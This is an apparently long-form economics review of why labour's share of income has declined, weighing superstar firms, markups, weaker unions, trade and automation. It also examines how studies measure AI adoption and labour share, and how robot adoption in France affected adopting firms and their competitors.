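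David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, found that most of the fall in labour's share in the United States came from the growth of firms with low labour shares, while the average firm's own share changed little. They used census records for 1982 to 2012 in six sectors, including manufacturing, retail and finance. In all six, sales became more concentrated in large firms. In the average retail industry, the four largest companies' share of sales roughly doubled, from about 15 to 30 per cent. Labour's share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most.

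In *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline* (2021), Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent found an even sharper contrast between the sector as a whole and the typical factory. Labour's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 61 per cent in 1967 to 41 per cent in 2012, but at the typical factory it rose by about three points. In their data, the decline comes from factories whose labour share fell as they grew, not, as Autor and colleagues argue, from those that always had low shares and then grew. A factory's labour share usually stayed low for only five to eight years.

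This explanation is compatible with automation, though economists often treat the two as rivals. Suppose a warehouse system costs $50 million and saves 5 per cent of payroll each year. A chain with a payroll of $2 billion buys it because it saves $100 million a year, while a chain with a payroll of $100 million would save only $5 million and doesn't buy it. The large chain's labour share falls, and it cuts its prices and takes customers from the small one. Firms that adopt robots have gained market share in this way. In the data, the typical firm's labour share hasn't changed, and the whole decline comes from a large, growing firm with a low share. In *Not a Typical Firm*, Joachim Hubmer and Pascual Restrepo (2021) model this process and find that automation by large firms can explain much of the fall in labour's share in manufacturing.

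The finding about large firms describes where labour's share fell but does not explain why. A retail chain, for example, might grow because of its warehouse robots, its bargaining with suppliers or its website.

Two of Kehrig and Vincent's results are hard to explain by automation. First, factories with low labour shares charged higher prices than their competitors for similar products, while a firm that automates to cut costs would more likely charge less. Second, the low shares rebounded within eight years, while a factory that had automated tasks should keep a low share for as long as the machines did the work. This pattern looks more like the result of a popular product that competitors later copied. Automation could still explain the rebound if competitors bought the same machines and pushed prices down, but then their labour shares would have fallen too, and the typical factory's share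 did not fall.

### Markups

Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated that the average markup at listed American companies rose from 21 per cent above marginal cost in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016. If labour's part of total cost stayed the same, and every unit cost the same to make, that rise would reduce labour's share of income by a quarter (1.21 ÷ 1.61 = 0.75). This is larger than the fall of about 17 per cent in the American share since 2000, which includes the decade after their data end.

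The estimated rise in markups implies a larger fall in labour's share than actually occurred, probably because markups don't account for overheads. A software company spends almost nothing to supply one more copy, so its markup is very high, but much of the revenue pays the programmers who wrote the product. Markups can therefore rise a lot without all of the increase going to owners. De Loecker and colleagues found that profits rose much less than markups, from about 1 to 8 per cent of sales.

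Profits offer a way to test whether markups or automation explain the fall in labour's share. If automation had caused the fall, the cost of capital, which is what firms must spend to own and finance their equipment, should have grown as a share of income. In *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, Simcha Barkai (2020) calculated this cost for American companies outside finance over the thirty years to 2014. He found that capital's and labour's shares of income both fell, while the share of pure profit, which is what remains after both, rose.

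This result supports the markup explanation, but it depends on an estimate of the return that investors require. That return can't be observed, so Barkai estimated it from interest rates, which fell steeply over the period. If investors continued to require more than the falling rates implied, some of the "pure profit" was part of the cost of capital.

More recent figures also show high profits. The JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, whom Phillips quotes, found that returns on capital at companies outside finance rose after the pandemic and were still unusually high in early 2026. Ordinary investment in more machinery would tend to lower the return on each extra dollar invested. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, profit per unit of output at these companies rose 17.8 per cent over the year to the second quarter of 2026, while labour cost per unit rose 0.4 per cent.

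But automation can also raise markups. A firm that automates before its competitors has lower costs and can keep its old price, so its markup rises until the others catch up. The Chinese study of robots and superstar firms found that robots helped leading firms gain market power. High profits are evidence against the simplest explanation, that the income labour lost went to pay for machines, but they don't show that technology was unimportant.

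### Weaker unions and trade

Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers (2020) argue in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* that workers have lost the ability to claim part of their employers' profits. They estimated the extra pay that American workers receive for being in a union, a large firm or a high-paying industry, compared with similar workers elsewhere. This extra pay fell from about 12 per cent of the net value added of companies outside finance in the early 1980s to about 6 per cent in the 2010s, a drop large enough to explain the whole fall in those companies' labour share over the period.

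In this account, a firm could pay its workers less with the same machines, tasks and prices as before. That makes it a real alternative to automation as an explanation, unlike the large-firm account. Bernstein points out in its favour that before 2000 labour's share usually rose when unemployment was low, because employers competed for staff, but that lately it has fallen despite low unemployment.

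The timing of the decline in unions does not fit the fall in labour's share well. Union membership fell from about 24 per cent of private-sector workers in 1973 to 9 per cent in 2000, so most of the decline came while labour's share was fairly stable. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, also compared industries and found only weak support for the decline in unions as a cause. Stansbury and Summers can reply that they measure more than unions, including the pay premium at large firms, which shrank later. Automation may also weaken workers' bargaining power before firms install any machines, because workers who could be replaced are in a poor position to ask for a rise.

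Elsby and colleagues gave trade the largest role. They estimated that growing import competition could explain 3.3 percentage points of the 3.9-point fall in the payroll share of American income over about 25 years. They think the main channel is offshoring, in which a company moves its most labour-intensive stages of production abroad. Suppose a firm has value added of 100 and a payroll of 60, and its assembly plant accounts for 30 of the value added and 25 of the payroll. If the firm closes the plant and buys the same work from abroad at the same cost, its value added falls to 70 and its payroll to 35, which lowers its labour share from 60 to 50 per cent.

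Replacing a plant's workers with robots would lower labour's share much as moving production abroad would, so the two explanations can't be told apart from the firm's accounts. Elsby and colleagues compared industries with different exposure to imports. But industries that make standard goods in large quantities are easy both to move abroad and to automate, so some of the effect Elsby and colleagues attribute to imports may be due to automation.

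Trade fits the start of the fall in 2001 well, because China joined the World Trade Organization that December. But in textbook theory, trade should raise labour's share in countries with many workers and little capital, yet Karabarbounis and Neiman found falls in China, India and Mexico. Trade is also a poor explanation for the latest drop, which came as the United States was raising tariffs.

### How much each cause explains

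The estimates add up to far more than the fall itself, though they cover different periods and countries. Markups alone would explain all of the fall, and lost bargaining power would explain all of it at companies outside finance. Imports would explain more than four-fifths, and cheap capital goods about half. In their review of this literature, *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, Gene Grossman and Ezra Oberfield (2022) argue that many of the studies describe different sides of the same change. For example, a firm that automates, grows, raises its markup and resists its union can count as evidence in four of these studies.

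A few economists have divided the fall in labour's share into parts that add up to the total. The McKinsey Global Institute (2019), in *A new look at the declining labor share*, does this for the US decline since about 2000.

| Cause | Part of the American fall |
|---|---|
| Booms and busts in commodities and property | 33% |
| Faster depreciation and more intellectual property | 26% |
| Large firms and consolidation | 18% |
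| Replacement of labour by capital, including automation | 12% |
| Globalisation and weaker bargaining power | 11% |

The largest item has little to do with automation or market power. Mining and property companies pay a small part of their income to workers, so labour's share of the whole economy falls when oil prices or rents rise. The second item reflects spending on assets such as software, which firms have to replace every few years. Some of that software does work that clerks used to do, so 12 per cent is probably too low for automation in the broad sense.

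Mai Chi Dao, Mitali Das and colleagues (2017) at the International Monetary Fund attributed about half of the fall in labour's share in advanced economies between the early 1990s and the mid-2010s to technology, and about a quarter to global integration. Their estimate for technology is far higher than McKinsey's 12 per cent, partly because the researchers disagree about the evidence and partly because the IMF team defines technology much more broadly. Their definition includes cheaper investment goods and the number of routine jobs a country stood to lose. Neither estimate includes generative AI.

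### What AI could account for in 2025 and 2026

For AI adoption to explain the fall of about 0.9 points in labour's share over the year to the third quarter of 2026, the share must have fallen much further at the firms that used AI. At the end of 2025, 17 per cent of firms used it. If they also produced 17 per cent of value added, their own labour share would have had to fall by 5.3 points in a single year. Large firms adopt AI more often, so adopters probably produce more than 17 per cent of value added. If they produced 50 per cent, the required fall would be 1.8 points.

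Firms have not reported effects from AI large enough to explain the latest fall in labour's share. Few of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen AI affect employment, and their forecasts imply a fall in labour's share of only about 0.3 points a year. Even if those effects arrived early, they would account for only a third of the latest fall. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) similarly quotes the Federal Reserve governor as finding "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, although Barr also saw signs that AI may be replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors.

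If AI had been taking over tasks on a large scale, output per hour should have grown unusually fast. It grew by 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, exactly its average annual growth since 1947, although it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter alone (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Hourly pay grew by more than twice as much as output per hour over the year, so labour's share would have risen if prices had been stable.

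Inflation therefore deserves much of the attention that AI receives. Some of the money from higher prices went to the government as customs duties, and after a war pushed up energy prices, some probably went to oil companies, which employ few people for what they earn. Pay usually takes time to catch up with a burst of inflation, so part of the latest fall in labour's share may reverse. Weak hiring, to which AI may have contributed, may also have made it harder for workers to demand higher pay.

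AI could lower labour's share without replacing any workers, because some of the companies that sell it are very profitable. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reported net income of 31.9 billion dollars for the quarter to October 2025, up from 19.3 billion a year earlier, an increase of about 50 billion at an annual rate. American nonfarm businesses produce roughly 23 trillion dollars of output a year. If all of Nvidia's extra profit counted as American income, it would lower labour's share by slightly more than 0.1 percentage points, by raising total income without reducing workers' pay. Other suppliers add to this effect, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the models, were losing money in 2025.

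Building data centres may matter more in the long run. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that investment in AI is crowding out housing and factories, and that a given amount of capital employs far fewer people in a data centre than in a factory or an office building. This would reduce the demand for labour whether or not AI can do anyone's job. For now the effect on employment is mixed, because people have to build the data centres. Roytburg cites a manager in Chicago who told the Federal Reserve that construction and manufacturing would be in recession without them.

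## Why studies of AI reach opposite results: what they measure

In European regions, more AI patents are associated with a lower labour share. At Chinese listed companies, more mentions of AI in annual reports are associated with a higher one, and at Italian firms that reported using AI in a survey, the share has not detectably changed. These results do not contradict one another, because the studies measure "AI" and "labour share" differently. In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (2026), Tania Babina, first author of the study of AI staff at American companies, argues that the choice of dataset can change the conclusion. Some datasets record who invents AI, and others record who uses it. Some cover the AI a company builds but not the AI it buys, and some capture what investors believe about a firm rather than what it does.

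The choice of measure matters even within one set of firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) looks separately at American firms' use of AI in business functions, their investment in it, and their workers' use of it for particular tasks. Use in business functions and investment in operations were associated with falling employment. Workers' use for tasks was not, once the regression included the other two. A survey about functions and a survey about tasks could therefore give different results for the same firms, although only 2 per cent of firms cut jobs.

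### What counts as AI

Patents are public and go back decades, but they record inventions, not their use. Counts of AI patents can also differ because researchers identify them in different ways. Minniti and colleagues count applications in the patent classes that the World Intellectual Property Organization lists as AI, without searching the text. Xue and colleagues search the abstracts of Chinese companies' patents for 73 terms, so their count would include a patent for a welding machine if its abstract mentioned a neural network. The European data also assign each application to the applicant's region, so an invention used in a Lille factory counts towards Paris if the company applied from its head office there.

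Word counts cover every listed company every year, including those that buy their AI from others. Zhu and colleagues took their terms from a classification that China's patent office issued in 2023. The average score, 0.92 on their logarithmic scale, corresponds to one or two mentions a year. A single sentence that takes a company from no mentions to one raises its score by 0.69, more than half a standard deviation. That sentence may describe a working system, a plan or a product for sale, and managers who want to impress investors have a reason to write it whether or not the firm uses AI. The terms also date from 2023, so a company that used AI in 2009 may have described the same work in other words.

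Job adverts and CVs show which firms are hiring people to work with AI. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site, counts a firm as an adopter if at least one of its adverts mentions AI. By November 2025, 5.7 per cent of US firms qualified, about a third of the Census Bureau's survey figure. This measure misses firms that buy chatbot subscriptions for their existing staff, because they don't need to advertise a job to do so.

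The test is also more likely to count large firms as adopters simply because they post more adverts. If one advert in 200 mentioned AI at random, a firm with 5 adverts would have a 2 per cent chance of counting as an adopter, and a firm with 500 would have a 92 per cent chance. Hiring Lab found that half of the top 1 per cent of advertisers had adopted AI, compared with 1.3 per cent of the smallest third. The counting rule probably explains some of that gap.

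Hiring-based measures have a worse problem in studies of labour's share, because they partly measure the outcome itself. A company that adds AI engineers scores higher on the measure and has a bigger payroll, even if the engineers achieve nothing. Babina and colleagues reduce this problem, but don't eliminate it, by measuring AI staff as a proportion of all staff.

Surveys measure AI use directly, but the results depend heavily on the question. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 per cent of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau, while 41 per cent of workers used generative AI at work, according to a survey of individuals. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries and put the share of firms using AI at 69 per cent.

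Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) explain part of the disagreement between studies in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, a post for the St. Louis Fed. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. An insurer whose marketing department wrote advertisements with a chatbot could truthfully answer no. The Bureau now asks about any business function, and the reported adoption rate has risen. The main European survey already asked the broader question, so European firms appeared to be ahead of American ones, even though surveys of workers showed Americans ahead. If the wording changed partway through the period a study covered, firms that had changed only their answer would look like new adopters and dilute any measured effect of AI.

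A yes-or-no question also puts a firm with one AI licence in the same group as a firm with a thousand, whereas spending records can separate them. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked the AI payments of 21,559 US firms to records of their workforces. Employment at the heaviest spenders grew by roughly 10 per cent after they adopted AI, and entry-level jobs by 12 per cent. Light spenders showed no significant change, so a survey that combined the two groups would have found an effect somewhere in between.

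Payment records miss free accounts and AI that comes bundled with other software. Suppliers often charge per user, so a firm that is hiring for unrelated reasons spends more on AI as it grows. Unless a study measures spending per employee, it will find that AI spending rises with hiring at such firms.

Exposure scores rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do. A firm's score is the average over its jobs and uses no data on adoption. If the jobs are those the firm had before AI arrived, the score has the advantage that the firm's later decisions can't affect it. But a law firm and a translation agency can have the same score when only one of them has bought any AI tools. Exposed firms also employ mostly office staff, so anything else that happened to office work after 2022 can look like an effect of AI. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* describes a more direct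 approach, a survey that shows workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, then asks which ones they perform and which ones AI regularly helps them complete.

These differences do not resolve the main disagreement. Zhu and colleagues find a higher labour share whether they count words or patents. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Skill Premium*, which also counts the patents of Chinese listed companies, suggests a lower one. So the choice between counting patents and counting words can't fully explain the gap between the European and Chinese results.

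### Revenue or value added, owned or rented

Studies of companies divide payroll by either revenue or value added, and the two ratios respond differently to the way a firm pays for AI. Suppose a firm has revenue of 100, spends 40 on materials and has a payroll of 36, so its value added is 60 and labour's share of value added is 60 per cent. It then spends 4 on AI and uses it to cut payroll to 30.

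Suppose a firm has revenue of 100 and a payroll of 30, and spends 4 on AI and 40 on other purchased inputs. If the firm owns the AI software, the 4 counts as investment, as it would for a robot, so value added is 60 and labour's share is 50 per cent. If the AI is a subscription, the 4 is deducted from value added, which falls to 56, and labour's share is 53.6 per cent. Payroll is 30 per cent of revenue in both cases.

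The firm might instead pay the 4 to its own programmers, which brings its payroll to 34. National statisticians would count the program as part of the firm's output, worth about what it cost, and add 4 to value added, but a researcher who calculates value added as sales minus purchases would leave that 4 out.

| | Value added | Payroll | Labour share | Payroll to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 36 | 60% | 36% |
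| Software the firm owns | 60 | 30 | 50% | 30% |
| Subscription | 56 | 30 | 53.6% | 30% |
| Own programmers, sales minus purchases | 60 | 34 | 56.7% | 34% |
| Own programmers, national accounts | 64 | 34 | 53.1% | 34% |

The gap of 3.6 points between owning and renting is more than ten times the 0.09 to 0.31 points by which Minniti and colleagues estimate that AI lowered labour's share. It also exceeds the 2.3 points that Zhu and colleagues report for 10 per cent more AI, a figure that overstates their estimate. With value added as the denominator, their coefficient implies a rise of only 0.46 points for one standard deviation more AI. A firm that only switched from owned software to a subscription at the same yearly cost would show a higher labour share without paying its workers more. Subtracting depreciation, the value that equipment and software lose as they age, removes much of this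 difference. If the firm has to replace its software every year, its value added after depreciation is 56, the same as with the subscription.

Dividing by revenue avoids the problem but brings back the one seen in the Spanish robot data, where a firm can lower its ratio just by buying more components from other firms. Zhu and colleagues get a positive result with either denominator, so this choice does not explain why their result differs from the European study's.

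For whole countries, economists also disagree about whether to subtract depreciation and taxes from income before calculating labour's share. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, subtracts both from private-sector income, which leaves about 23.7 trillion dollars for the second quarter of 2026. It finds that labour's share of this amount was within its historical range, while the first official estimate for the same quarter put labour's share at a record low.

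### Software and research as investment

Until 1999 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American national accounts, treated business spending on software as a running cost, like the subscription in the example. It then reclassified software as investment, and in 2013 did the same for research and for artistic works such as films. Each change raised measured value added by the amount of the spending and counted the whole increase as capital income.

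*Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, 2019) gives the figures for private industry. In 2017, employees received 8,478 billion dollars. Value added was 16,203 billion under the old rules and 17,032 billion under the new ones, so labour's share was 52.3 and 49.8 per cent respectively. In 1947, when firms spent little on research or software, the shares were 51.5 and 51.1 per cent. From 1947 to 2017, labour's share therefore rose by 0.8 percentage points under the old rules and fell by 1.3 under the new ones.

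Koh and colleagues use a broader measure that includes government and divides self-employed income between labour and capital. They find that labour's share on this measure fell from 54.2 to about 51 per cent under the new rules and had no trend under the old ones. They conclude that the reclassification explains the entire decline, and repeat the claim for a 90-year period in the version published in 2020.

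The new rules have a sound basis. A firm that pays programmers 4 usually has a program worth about 4 at the end of the year, and the programmers' wages are already in its payroll. Koh and colleagues object to assigning *all* of the added income to capital, because founders and engineers often accept low pay in return for shares. At early funding stages, founders and employees own on average 52 per cent of a start-up. If statisticians divided the added income between workers and owners in the same proportion as other income, the reclassification would not change labour's share.

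Barkai, Nallareddy and Ogneva (2025), in *Capitalization of Intellectual Property Products Does Not Explain the Decline*, use the same data to reject Koh and colleagues' conclusion. Koh and colleagues fit one straight line through the whole period, but labour's share was roughly stable for decades and then fell, while investment in software and research rose gradually throughout. Adjusting labour's share for that gradual rise can flatten the fitted line without removing the recent fall.

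Barkai and colleagues also find that depreciation cancels nearly all of the growth in this kind of investment, because software and research lose their value fast. Koh and colleagues' own figures support this. The reclassification lowers labour's share in 2017 by 2.5 percentage points before depreciation is subtracted, but by only 0.5 points afterwards, from 59.1 to 58.6 per cent.

Barkai and colleagues have the stronger argument about recent decades. The new rules lowered the share by about two points more in 2017 than in 1947, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series fell by about seven points in the ten years after 2000.

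### Owners' pay recorded as profit

A dentist who owns a practice can take $200,000 out of it as salary or as profit for the same work. Since 1986, American tax law has favoured taking profit over salary for owners of pass-through businesses. These businesses pay no corporate income tax, and their profits are reported on the owners' personal tax returns.

Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, followed 183,000 companies that switched to pass-through tax status between 2000 and 2012. In the year of the switch, reported pay fell by more than 2 per cent of sales and reported profit rose to match. The obvious explanation is that the companies relabelled pay as profit, since a company rarely changes its technology in the same year as its tax status. Large companies relabelled less, so the relabelled pay for all such companies together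 is 1.22 per cent of sales. Counting it as pay raises labour's share of US corporate income in 2017 by 0.89 percentage points.

Many law firms, consultancies and investment firms organised as partnerships, which the national accounts place outside the corporate sector. These firms have high labour shares, so leaving them out lowers the corporate average. Smith and colleagues calculate that including them adds another 0.79 percentage points. The corporate labour share fell from 62.9 per cent in 1978 to 57.9 per cent in 2017, and the two corrections together remove 32 per cent of that fall. All of the remaining fall came after the early 2000s.

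More than half of the correction comes from skilled services such as law, medicine and finance. AI adoption is also high in professional services and finance (Federal Reserve, 2026). In a study that compares American industries by their use of AI, relabelled pay could therefore look like an effect of the technology.

### Pay in shares

Employees of large listed companies receive part of their pay in shares and stock options, and official figures miss most of it. Tax rules treat many of these grants as capital gains, and employees typically wait five years or more before they receive the money. *Human Capitalists* (Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan, 2022) instead uses the number of shares companies must disclose that they have set aside for staff to estimate the value of new grants each year from 1960 to 2019.

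In American manufacturing, the grants were worth 7 per cent of value added in 2019, and in recent years 78 per cent of their value went to people below the top executives. The national accounts captured only about 35 per cent of these grants. Counting all of them reduces the fall in manufacturing's labour share since the 1980s by 32 per cent. Highly skilled staff's share of value added fell from 17 to 11 per cent if only wages are counted, but hardly fell if the grants are included.

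How much of this money is pay remains unsettled. Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (2026) points out that when shares given as pay rise in value, the tax rules tend to count some of the gain as capital income. Suppose an engineer receives shares worth 10 and later sells them for 30. Eisfeldt and colleagues would count the 10 as pay, since that was the value of the grant. The other 20 is harder to call pay, because an outside investor who bought the shares on the day of the grant would have made the same gain without working there.

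Zhu and colleagues measure cash paid to and for employees, so a Chinese company that pays its AI engineers partly in shares appears to pay them less than it does. Counting the shares would probably make their positive result somewhat larger.

The 32 per cent for pay in shares can't be added to the 32 per cent for pass-throughs, because the first figure covers only manufacturing and the second covers the whole corporate sector. Koh and colleagues' argument about founders and engineers also overlaps with both.

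### When labour costs lead to AI

Expensive labour gives firms a reason to automate. Suppose a union wins a pay rise that lifts a firm's labour share from 60 to 65 per cent, and the firm responds by buying AI, which brings the share down to 63. AI has lowered the share by two points, but anyone who compares the firm with similar firms still at 60 per cent would naturally conclude that AI raised it.

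*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that, between 2016 and 2025, large American companies with more AI did not consistently have more revenue per employee. One explanation it offers is that, outside the technology sector, firms with less productive staff may find AI more attractive. Such firms also spend more of their revenue on payroll, unless their pay is proportionally lower.

The error can also make AI appear to lower the labour share. Very profitable firms have low labour shares and plenty of money for AI projects. A firm that adopts AI in a bad year, when its labour share has jumped from 60 to 67.5 per cent, will probably see the share fall as its sales recover, with or without AI. Firm fixed effects don't correct for a pay rise or a bad year, because these are temporary.

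Some studies use timing to separate cause from effect. Minniti and colleagues relate each region's labour share to the previous year's share and to AI patents in the current and previous years. This helps if a year is long enough, but it may not be, since companies often start the research behind a patent years earlier, perhaps because they already expect wages to rise. Checking whether adopters were already different before they adopted AI is more convincing. Humlum and Vestergaard did this and found that the 9 per cent pay gap in Denmark existed before ChatGPT.

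An outside push to adopt the technology deals with reverse causation most directly, because the firm's own wage bill did not cause it. The Chinese robot subsidies and the supply of graduates from universities strong in AI both come close to this. The American peers matched to European firms in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* are a weaker case, because the matching depends on the European firms' own characteristics.

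Even a valid instrument measures the effect only on firms that adopted the technology because of it. A subsidy for equipment attracts firms that want to replace labour with machines, and Cheng and colleagues found that labour's share fell. A supply of AI graduates attracts firms that adopt AI by hiring people, and Babina and colleagues found that employment grew almost as fast as sales. Both findings can be correct, but neither is much of a guide to what happens at a firm that adopts AI by buying a subscription.

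The table compares the main AI studies. Only the first four measure labour's share or the payroll-to-revenue ratio.

| Study | Measure of AI | Denominator | Period | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minniti and colleagues | Patents per worker | Value added | 2000–2017 | European regions | Negative |
| Zhu and colleagues | Words in annual reports | Revenue; value added as a check | 2008–2022 | Chinese listed companies | Positive |
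| Xue and colleagues | Patents | Revenue | 2012–2022 | Chinese listed companies | Positive, without firm effects |
| Ropele and Tagliabracci | Survey of firms | Value added | 2016–2024 | Italian firms with 50 or more staff | No significant change |
| Babina and colleagues | CVs | None | 2010–2018 | US listed companies | Sales and employment both up |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Survey of workers | None | To December 2024 | Danish workers and workplaces | No significant change in earnings or hours |
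| Yotzov and colleagues | Survey of executives | None | Three years to winter 2025–26 | Firms in four countries | Nine in ten report no effect on employment |

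## From firms to sectors: why results for adopting firms do not add up

Suppose two rival firms employ 100 people each. One adopts AI, wins customers from its rival and grows to 110 people, while the rival shrinks to 90. A study that compares adopters with non-adopters would find a gap of 20 jobs, but the sector still employs 200 people. Most firm studies of robots and AI make this comparison, so adding up their results does not give the effect on a sector. The effect on labour's share is even harder to work out from firm results, because a sector's share depends on the size of each firm as well as on how each firm divides its income.

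### Splitting a sector's change into two parts

A sector's labour share is the average of its firms' labour shares, with each firm weighted by its part of the sector's value added. Between two dates,

change in the sector's share = Σ (average weight × change in the firm's share) + Σ (average share × change in the firm's weight)

where Σ means adding up over all firms, and "average" means the average of the two dates. The first sum is the change within firms. The second is reallocation, the effect of some firms growing while others shrink.

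| | Part of the sector's value added | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 50% → 30% | 70% → 72% |
| Firm B | 50% → 70% | 40% → 41% |
| Sector | 100% | 55% → 50.3% |

In this example, the change within firms is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1, or +1.4 points. Reallocation is 71 × (−0.2) + 40.5 × 0.2, or −6.1 points. Each firm now pays a larger share of its income to workers, yet workers' share of the sector's income has fallen by 4.7 points.

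Economists also split a sector's labour share in another way, which is easy to misread. The first part is the simple average of firms' labour shares, in which a corner workshop counts as much as a car plant. The second is a covariance term, equal to the difference between the sector's labour share and that average. It becomes more negative as larger firms' labour shares fall relative to those of smaller firms.

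Suppose one large firm produces half of a sector's value added and 99 small firms produce the rest, all with a labour share of 60 per cent. The large firm automates and its labour share drops to 50 per cent. The sector's share falls by 5 points, but the simple average across firms falls by only 0.1, so the covariance term accounts for the other 4.9. No firm has grown or shrunk, and the first formula would count all 5 points as a change within firms. A large covariance term is therefore weak evidence that firms that always had low labour shares have grown.

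### French robot buyers and their competitors

The best-documented case is French manufacturing between 2010 and 2015. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 firms and used a ministry survey, suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files to identify 598 that bought industrial robots. These 598 were about 1 per cent of the sample but employed 20 per cent of manufacturing workers. Twelve of the 21 firms with more than 5,000 workers bought robots, compared with 37 of the 34,280 firms with ten or fewer.

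The table shows how much more the robot buyers changed over the five years than other firms in the same industry, allowing for location and for initial size and productivity.

| | Each firm counts equally | Firms weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|
| Value added | +20% | +9% |
| Hours worked | +11% | +5% |
| Hourly pay | +0.9% | no significant change |
| Labour share | −4.3 points | −2.7 points |
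| Payroll-to-revenue ratio | −0.7 points | −1.2 points |

The French figure in the last row is much smaller than the fall of 5 to 7 points that the Spanish robot study reported in the same ratio. This strengthens the suspicion that a few extreme values inflated the Spanish figure. As in Spain, some of the robot buyers may have been growing anyway, and the French comparison has no instrument to rule this out.

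Robot buyers probably also took business from other firms. Those that exported cut their export prices by between 1 and 6 per cent relative to other firms, though only the weighted estimates near the top of that range are statistically significant. To measure the effect on competitors, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the share of each firm's market held by robot buyers. For example, two firms may both mainly make car seats, but one also sells office chairs in competition with a robot buyer. Comparing the two shows what happens to a firm when its competitors automate.

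A firm's hours of work fell by 2.5 per cent for each additional 10 per cent of its market held by firms that bought robots. Its value added fell by 2.1 per cent, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

The net effect on manufacturing employment was a loss of 3.2 per cent, even though every estimate for the robot adopters themselves shows job growth. Adopters' employment grew by 3.5 per cent in the regression that includes competitors' robots. Because adopters accounted for 20 per cent of manufacturing employment, this added 0.7 per cent to the sector's total (0.20 × 3.5). Losses at competitors subtracted 3.9 per cent (0.156 × 25). The 0.156 is the adopters' 20 per cent share of employment multiplied by the 78 per cent of their markets that other firms held on average.

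The net loss is less certain than the hiring. If the two estimates are independent, their standard errors imply a 95 per cent interval from −6.6 per cent to just above zero. In the appendix to the longer version, Acemoglu and colleagues find losses of 1.2 to 4.1 per cent, depending on the method. They also compare whole industries, which avoids adding up firms. Industries where robot adoption was 20 percentage points higher lost 1.4 to 2.9 per cent of their hours, but none of those four estimates is significant at the 5 per cent level. All these calculations leave out jobs created in other industries, for example when people who pay less for a car spend more on restaurants.

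Labour shares at French adopters' competitors didn't measurably change. This weakens the idea that lost sales at competitors explain the higher labour shares in Chinese cities with more robots, because the same effect should have raised labour shares at the French competitors. A rise of about 0.7 points for each 10-point increase in competitors' adoption is still within the margin of error, so a small effect remains possible.

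Labour's share of French manufacturing income fell by 0.93 points over the period. The simple average across firms rose by 2.37 points, but the covariance term fell by 3.29. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute 2.68 points of that last fall to robot buyers being large from the start while their labour shares fell relative to other firms', and another 0.14 points to robot buyers' further growth. Robot buyers began with about the same labour shares as other firms, so the French decline looks more like the large firm that automates in the example above than like the growth of firms whose labour shares were always low.

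But 2.68 points is too much to attribute to robots. The robot buyers produced about 20 per cent of manufacturing value added, so a fall of 4.3 points in their labour share would lower the sector's by about 0.9 points, and a fall of 2.7 points would lower it by about 0.5. The decomposition uses raw changes, whereas the regressions compare firms that started out alike. Much of the difference probably comes from a fall in large firms' labour shares that would have happened even without robots. Even so, 0.5 to 0.9 points is more than half of the sector's fall.

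### Why the typical firm's share can rise

The American pattern is similar, over a longer period and on a larger scale. The median manufacturing firm's labour share has risen from 71 to 74 per cent since the 1980s, while manufacturing's overall labour share fell by about 20 percentage points between 1982 and 2012. *Not a Typical Firm* (Hubmer and Restrepo, 2023) shows how cheaper capital goods could cause both changes.

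Their argument depends on the fixed cost of automating, which only the larger chain could justify in the earlier warehouse example. When robots become cheaper, large firms automate more tasks and their labour shares fall, but the median firm still can't justify the cost. It keeps using ordinary equipment that complements its workers, and that equipment has become cheaper too. With an elasticity of substitution below 1, the firm then spends a smaller share of its income on capital, which leaves a larger share for labour.

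A rough calculation shows this could be enough. Capital prices fell by 108 log points over the three decades, to about a third of their original level (e^−1.08 = 0.34). Suppose the median firm makes no pure profit, so that capital receives 29 per cent of its income, and its elasticity of substitution is 0.9. Capital's share then falls to 29 × 0.34^0.1, or 26 per cent, and labour's share rises from 71 to 74 per cent. The elasticity of 0.9 was chosen to match the data, but it is not an unusual value.

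There is direct evidence that large firms automate more. In a US Census Bureau survey of 300,000 firms covering 2016 to 2018, the largest 1 per cent of firms in each industry were on average 1.7 times as likely to use automation technologies, including AI, as firms slightly above the median size, and about 3 times as likely to use robots. Hubmer and Restrepo also estimated how much output rises when a listed company uses 1 per cent more capital. For the largest manufacturers, the estimate rose from 0.11 per cent before 1980 to 0.31 per cent after 2000, which suggests that machines now do far more of their production.

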